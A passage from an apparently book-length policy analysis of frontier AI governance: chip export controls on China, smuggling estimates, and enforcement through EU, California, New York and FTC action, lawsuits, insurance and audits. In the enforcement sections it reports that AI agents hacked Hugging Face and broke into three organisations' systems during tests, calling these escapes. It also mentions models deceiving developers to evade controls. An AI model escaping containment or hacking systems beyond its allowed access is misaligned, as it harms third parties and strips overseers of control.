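The earlier invented example, with countries in place of firms, shows where the disagreement lies. At a 40% chance of catastrophe, a country that builds the technology first can expect −2, and one that lets a rival build it can expect −8. If the country bans it at home, and a rival then builds it with probability q, the expected value is −8q. The ban is the better choice when

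8q < 2,

or when q is below 25%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will reject the ban whatever q is, because building first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and a ban can never be worth more than 0. Opponents and supporters may therefore disagree about the danger, about foreign rivals or about both.

Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. Nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and if tests then show that it is superintelligent, the ban has already failed. A workable law would probably have to restrict something that officials can measure before training. The obvious candidate is the amount of computing power used, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit.

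## Restrictions on access to computing power

A government that wants to act before a model exists can count the developer's chips. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are an especially effective point of control. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical goods that a seller can refuse to supply, and a data centre holding thousands of them is hard to hide. Since 2022 the United States has restricted chip sales to developers in China under the same body of export law that it later applied to Anthropic's models.

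### Few makers, many chips

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. The US and its allies can therefore restrict Chinese developers by withholding both finished chips and the equipment that Chinese chipmakers need.

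China has few good alternatives to Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

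### The rules since 2022

American officials have rewritten the rules several times, usually after companies found a way to keep trading. The history below draws on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and, for the events of 2026, The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

| Date | Change in US policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
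| October 2023 | Limits tightened to cover both | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, until July | Smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in about three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports |
| November 2026 | Licences required for large-scale rental abroad | Moonshot, a Chinese developer, looked harder for capacity in Europe |

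In late 2026 Nvidia still can't sell China its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. It is allowed to sell the older H200 to approved customers, and it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland.

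The rental market had grown because companies with headquarters in China could not buy the best chips but apparently could use them in data centres owned by others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, and some operators that already serve such customers must get permission by February 17, 2027.

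The rule may not survive a court challenge. It departs from the Commerce Department's traditional view of cloud computing, and the department had backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over rentals. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the department has now acted without the bill.

### How Chinese developers adapted

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of economising. Its technical report for the V3 model, released in December 2024, describes a training run of 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips. The model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word fragment it processed, which greatly reduced the calculation needed. Any developer might do that to save money, but DeepSeek's engineers also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication between chips. Giving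 up that capacity makes most sense on a chip like the H800, whose links the manufacturer had slowed to satisfy US rules.

Efficiency did not remove the need for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. A year later, in its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to using less computing power in training than the leading closed models. The new rental limit allows a training run like the original V3's, which 750 chips could complete in about five months, but a flagship model of 2026 needs far more computing power.

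Chinese developers have been slower to move to Chinese chips. Training at scale on them is possible: in a 2025 paper, Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But Huawei had a strong incentive to make its own product work. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that DeepSeek is now rewriting its software for Huawei's system.

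The November rule has put Moonshot in the most difficult position, because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing access to those providers entirely could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay it into 2027. Zhipu has instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter of that size, and said that a new design let it match much larger models.

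One of the sources blamed Zhipu's delay on American companies' defences against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) as well as on chip controls. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and those about the new rule are mostly predictions.

It is unclear whether chip shortages also explain why Chinese companies often release open-weight models. A company with too few chips to serve the whole world can let customers run the model on their own chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to use across Chinese industry, which chip controls do little to prevent. That explains why open release suits China, but it doesn't show that scarcity caused it. Liang described open release as a matter of culture more than commerce, and Meta and Amazon have released open weights with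 no shortage of chips.

### How many chips get through

By Epoch AI's count, indictments and press investigations describe the diversion of chips with the computing capacity of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Half of that capacity comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

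Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled, including those nobody caught. It adjusted the diversion cases for false reports and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Combining the two produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggled chips.

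The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time, so smugglers weakened the controls considerably. But it is only about as much as one American developer, xAI, had. Later trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

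A study found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns are limited evidence of smuggling, because training on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would presumably produce them too.

### What the gap between models measures

Chinese models lag behind American ones, as they should if the controls work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared general test scores on December 3. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had first reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

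The gap is wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on its own hacking tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has started to grow again.

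The effect of the controls depends on how large the gap would have been without them, which none of these figures measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tighter controls, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. By past trends, that should put them 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, leaving 6.5 months. The gap can therefore be small even when chip scarcity has a large effect.

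The same figures give a rough idea of what a leak in the controls is worth. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth about 3.25 months. If Chinese developers lost the third of their chips that smugglers supplied, the American advantage would rise from 16 to 24 times and the expected lead by about

3.25 × log₂(24/16) ≈ 1.9 months.

The controls account for only part of the 16-fold advantage. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Beijing has also chosen to do without some chips it could have had, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, which have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. Measures of the American lead based on public releases miss what companies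 have not released, and ChinaTalk adds another two months to the lead to account for this.

### Slowing a rival or building up its suppliers

Critics say the controls give Huawei a captive market. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's, and each company that does so makes it easier for the next to switch. Some evidence suggests faster substitution. Huawei said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend 960DT training chip would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud").

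Supporters reply that a good chip design is of little use without the factories to mass-produce it. IFP opposed selling the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, arguing that Huawei could make only small numbers of a comparable chip. Epoch AI's production estimates support this, as does its finding that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 also weakens the critics' case. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese regulators held them back to protect domestic chipmakers, so access to American chips did not end China's drive for self-sufficiency.

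The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers now while giving Chinese chipmakers more customers and urgency. Controls on equipment and memory affect the balance between these effects more than those on finished chips, because they limit how quickly Huawei can meet the extra demand. People who expect the most important AI systems within two or three years will mostly care about the slowdown, while those who expect them in the late 2030s have more reason to worry about Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

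### Holding a developer back and making it careful

Chip controls are the strongest outside constraint any government has put on frontier developers, but they do not reward safety. A Chinese company that tests its models thoroughly is refused the same chips as one that tests nothing. The controls do not change the penalty for carelessness in the condition c ≤ pF + N. They may raise c, the cost of care, because a company with few chips gives up more progress when it uses some of them for testing.

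Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows that a lag in capability doesn't guarantee safety. The non-profit SaferAI found it only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology, but it refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The missing safeguards may have nothing to do with chip scarcity.

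The controls could still make American developers more careful by giving them the spare time that Amodei's plan relies on. Anthropic argues that a secure lead would also make safety talks with China more likely to succeed, but it profits from weaker competitors, so its argument needs independent support. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the extra time will ever be used. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough, and "get ahead first" can justify postponing restraint forever. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that restraint need not wait for a larger lead, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies held each new model back for six months, their rivals would also lose about six months of material to learn from.

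Some practical lessons from export controls also apply to safety rules. Companies design products to fit just inside a numerical limit, as Nvidia did with three chips in a row. A rule about who owns chips misses those who rent them, so officials need to know who is using the computing power. The experience with smuggling is probably less relevant, because selling controlled chips is legal inside China and the Chinese government does not want to help enforce American law. A developer subject to its own government's safety rule would face inspectors at home and could get chips lawfully by complying.

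### Making access conditional

Several researchers have proposed using chips to enforce safety duties directly. Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and report them to the government, much as banks check their clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that cloud companies check that developers follow the rules and cut off those that don't. A developer might have to show a current certificate of outside testing before starting a large training run. Chips could also help states check that others are keeping a treaty.

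Such a system would make p large because the provider can see how much computing power a customer uses, and F large because a frontier developer can't train without that power. Cutting off all computing power would also punish the developer's customers, so a regulator could more credibly threaten to refuse capacity for new training while leaving existing services running.

The main practical obstacle is who owns the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train frontier models themselves, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. These companies would be policing themselves, companies they have invested in, or their rivals, so there is good reason for a public body to issue the certificates. If a developer already owns its chips, a regulator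 can only threaten to block future purchases.

The US already attaches conditions to H200 licences. Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with export rules, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States. Neither condition concerns the safety of the models that buyers train. Adding a safety condition would give Chinese developers a reason to take care that the present controls don't provide, but only if doing so improved their chances of getting chips. Suppose a licence is worth 5 to a developer and the safety duties cost it 1. If officials approve 10% of applicants whether or not they comply, the developer gains nothing by complying. If compliance raises the chance of approval to 40%, the developer gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, which exceeds the cost. But if Beijing then blocks half of the approved imports, the average gain falls to 0.75, which is less than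 the cost, and the developer won't comply.

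## Enforcement by regulators, courts and private claimants

Most rules for frontier developers depend on someone noticing a breach and penalizing the company. Few are backed by a threat to withhold chips or take a product off the market. In the condition c ≤ pF + N, penalizing breaches works mainly through p, the chance of punishment, and F, the size of the penalty. As of December 2026, the laws that set F are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, but regulators have only begun to investigate.

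### Catching more breaches or raising the fine

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, an offender who cares only about the average outcome breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of being punished, so doubling that chance deters as much as doubling the fine. Inspectors cost money and larger fines cost the state almost nothing, so the theory seems to favour rare inspections and very large fines. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 review of the evidence, which mostly concerned individuals and prison sentences. For companies, there are more practical reasons to favour better detection over larger fines.

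One is that the law limits the fine. The ceiling for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. Take a breach worth $200 million to the company, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The fine deters it only if

p > 200/1,500 ≈ 13%.

If the real chance of the full fine is 5%, the regulator would need a fine of $4 billion, or 8% of turnover, which the Act doesn't allow. At 20%, $1 billion is enough.

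Fines also arrive late. If investigation and appeals take five years, and the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine has a present value of about $930 million. The chance of punishment then has to exceed 21% to deter the breach. An inspector who finds the breach early can stop it before it does any harm. Early discovery also affects N, because customers and staff have to hear about a breach before they can think less of the company for it.

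The table applies four laws to the same $200 million breach. One of them, California's SB 1047, never took effect because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The example assumes this computing power cost $1 billion.

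| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of the full fine needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 13% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | One fine cannot deter the breach |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | One fine cannot deter the breach |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million, then $300 million | 67% for a repeat violation |

A California court would have to find 200 separate violations, and impose the maximum fine for each, to cancel out the $200 million gain. A New York court would have to find 68. A fixed cap is also a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

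Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even the original maximum would have made no difference in this example. If the law changes what large developers do, it probably does so through its disclosure requirements.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until August 2, 2026. The Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

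The Office has few people to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which has also opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on a developer's models (The Brussels Times (2026), *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

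Most leading developers had agreed to a way of complying before anyone could fine them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does.

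The signatures are weak evidence that the prospect of fines made developers safer, because most of these companies already had safety frameworks and signing offered them simpler dealings with the regulator. The refusals are more informative. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it expected safety to be the least burdensome of the three.

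The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are the Office's first big case. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said in July that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"; 高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If the officials are right, both companies reported the incidents before the Commission had the power to fine them for staying silent.

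In October the Office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

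The companies may have a good defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say it therefore doesn't cover models that were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during the test phase but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Act's text partly supports the official, because the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies can reply that they never meant to test in the real world. Another possible argument against the companies, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, is that the escapes show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

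The official's interpretation would leave a careless test unpunished unless the model escaped. It would still give developers a reason to pay for better containment, but perhaps not a strong one. If an improvement lowers the chance of an escape from 2% to 0.5%, and every escape brings a $1.5 billion fine, the improvement saves the company $22.5 million on average. If only half of escapes bring the fine, it saves about $11 million. A company that counted only the fine would spend no more than this expected saving, even if an escape could do many billions of dollars of damage to other people.

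The maximum fine also depends on the previous financial year's turnover, so it lags behind revenue in this fast-growing industry. A developer with turnover of $50 billion this year and $20 billion last year faces a maximum fine of $600 million, so deterring the $200 million breach requires a 33% chance of the full fine.

Before August, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's president asking it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months later the Commission has not opened a formal case. It has a political reason for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price", and every such threat lowers a developer's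 estimate of p.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical knowledge, while public bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check those claims, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions.

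The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no serious damage, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that SB 53 did not require a report.

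California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into that attack anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The inquiry also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers to California laws in general and does not mention SB 53. General laws against hacking and unfair business practices may be more useful to Bonta than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

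An investigation can change a company's conduct before it leads to any penalty. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI over nonconsensual sexualised images that people were making with its Grok model. The same month, xAI said it had introduced measures to refuse such requests. Bonta kept the case open and told Reuters that stopping didn't excuse what the company had already done, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The European Commission also opened an investigation over Grok that month, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to California's.

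New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, but it requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. The 72 hours begin once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is over to report, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York also has more officials overseeing its law, including a new office within the state's financial regulator that requires large developers to register. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help review their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

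In November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The unit is still hiring lawyers and appears to be the first of its kind in the country, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Investments like this could considerably raise the probability of a penalty (p), but they can't make up for a fine (F) as low as $3 million.

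In January, Illinois will start enforcing a similar law that also requires independent audits. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of running a separate system for each state. If they do, New York's deadline and Illinois's audit requirement will affect developers across the country, unless Congress overrides the state laws.

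### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an AI developer without an AI-specific law, because it can sue any company for unfair or deceptive practices. A safety promise can be deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company that advertises outside testing of every model and then skips the tests could face a case even though nobody required it to make the promise.

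The FTC rarely imposes a large fine for a first offence. It usually settles for an order that controls the company's future conduct, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. Orders can also require a company to delete models or stop using a technology. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A similar order against a frontier developer could cost it much more than a state fine.

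On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

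The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. According to AI Central, a newsletter that shares his distrust of the companies' calls for regulation, he has also described their safety campaign as an attempt to use compliance costs to keep out competitors. These views are compatible, because a company that lobbies for rules that hurt its rivals may also have misled its own customers.

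Deception law holds developers to the safety claims they make, so it bears hardest on the companies that promise the most. Unfairness law also covers companies that make no safety claims, but the FTC has to show actual or likely substantial injury to consumers. That is much easier to show for a chatbot that harms its users than for a model that might one day escape its developer's control.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and their cases can lead to very large payments. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to California and 28 other states, which had accused it of designing features to addict children, according to the Associated Press's *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). By comparison, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The states had sued in 2023, so Meta earned revenue from the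 disputed features for nearly three years before it settled. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### Private lawsuits and insurance

People who are harmed can sue without waiting for an official to act, although the RAISE Act does not allow private lawsuits over breaches of the Act. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with their son. OpenAI expanded its protections for teenagers soon afterwards, according to Jacobs's *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*. Character.AI, which faced similar lawsuits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The Raine case also inspired a California law on chatbots and children.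 These changes happened without a court ordering anyone to pay damages to the Raine family.

These lawsuits changed products that the companies were already selling to the public, but did little to change how fast developers train models or how they test them internally. Claims work best when there is an identifiable victim and a clear measure of loss. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors didn't have to prove how much each copy had cost them. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company has to prove its own losses, which may be small even if the incident reveals a serious danger.

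Contracts may protect developers less than they expect. In November 2026 a senior New York enforcement lawyer warned that terms of service might not fully protect the maker of an AI agent that mishandles a customer's money (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*). Customers might also be able to sue under product liability law.

Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. For example, a careless type of test might lead to a $10 million accident one time in 100 and a $100 billion disaster one time in 100,000. The disaster adds $1 million to the expected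 harm of each test. A court could account for this by adding $100 million to the damages for each smaller accident, since 1% of $100 million is $1 million. The developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster.

Juries would struggle to arrive at the one-in-100,000 figure, because they would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, with experts on each side who disagree enormously. American courts are also wary of punitive damages that greatly exceed the harm in the case before them, and in this example they would be ten times the harm.

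Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to prevent them, so it may inspect developers or charge careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with power companies. This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and insurance weakens deterrence because the insurer bears part of the cost of a careless developer's accidents.

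Insurers have been reluctant to take on these risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is small compared with the claims it might face. The following month, the newspaper reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Developers that can't buy cover must bear their own losses up to the point of bankruptcy. They still have an incentive to avoid moderate accidents, but they have no insurer with its own reasons to inspect them.

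### How breaches come to light

Most evidence of a breach is inside the company, so enforcers rely on the company to report its failures, an auditor to find them or an employee to reveal them.

A company that reports an incident may be giving the state evidence against itself. Suppose that publicity about an incident would cost it $50 million in business. If it hides the incident and is discovered, it loses the same $50 million and faces up to $2 million in fines under SB 53, for the original breach and for the failure to report. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding the incident costs 0.2 × $52 million = $10.4 million on average, compared with $50 million if the company reports it and the state immediately publishes the report.

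California keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. If a confidential report still has a 10% chance of leading to a lawsuit and publicity, the expected cost of reporting is about $5.1 million (0.1 × $51 million), so the company now prefers to report. Secrecy therefore gives the state more information but leaves customers, researchers and rival developers with less. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported.

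Audits can find problems that developers don't admit. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, one of which will require auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce their liability if a model causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). This gives companies that expect lawsuits a reason to accept an audit, but the incentive is weaker for dangers that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

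Who chooses and pays the auditor can matter as much as whether there is an audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already had to undergo pollution audits. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) found that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. California's independence rules prohibit some conflicts of interest, but AI developers can still choose an auditor they expect to be lenient. A shortage of people who understand frontier models makes the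 problem worse, because an auditor may hope to work for the developer later.

Employees can report problems that auditors miss. SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

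These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and amendments removed contractors from the bill. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to find a hidden test result, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In September 2026, New York's attorney general's office tried to reach more people by inviting workers throughout the AI industry to submit complaints through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* notes that the office can already act on such complaints under data security and computer hacking laws.

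Whistleblowers receive no payment under SB 53. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine would be only $300,000, which is little compensation for a researcher who may lose shares worth millions and struggle to find another job in a small industry. Larger fines would therefore also improve detection if whistleblowers received a share.

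### Escalation and the power to close a market

A regulator that can only impose a ruinous penalty will seldom use it, and companies know this. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a pyramid of responses. The regulator begins with persuasion and warnings, moves on to fines if the company doesn't cooperate, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. Most cases end in the early stages because both sides know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. Smaller steps also limit the damage when officials are mistaken about a danger, which is likely in AI because the evidence is so uncertain.

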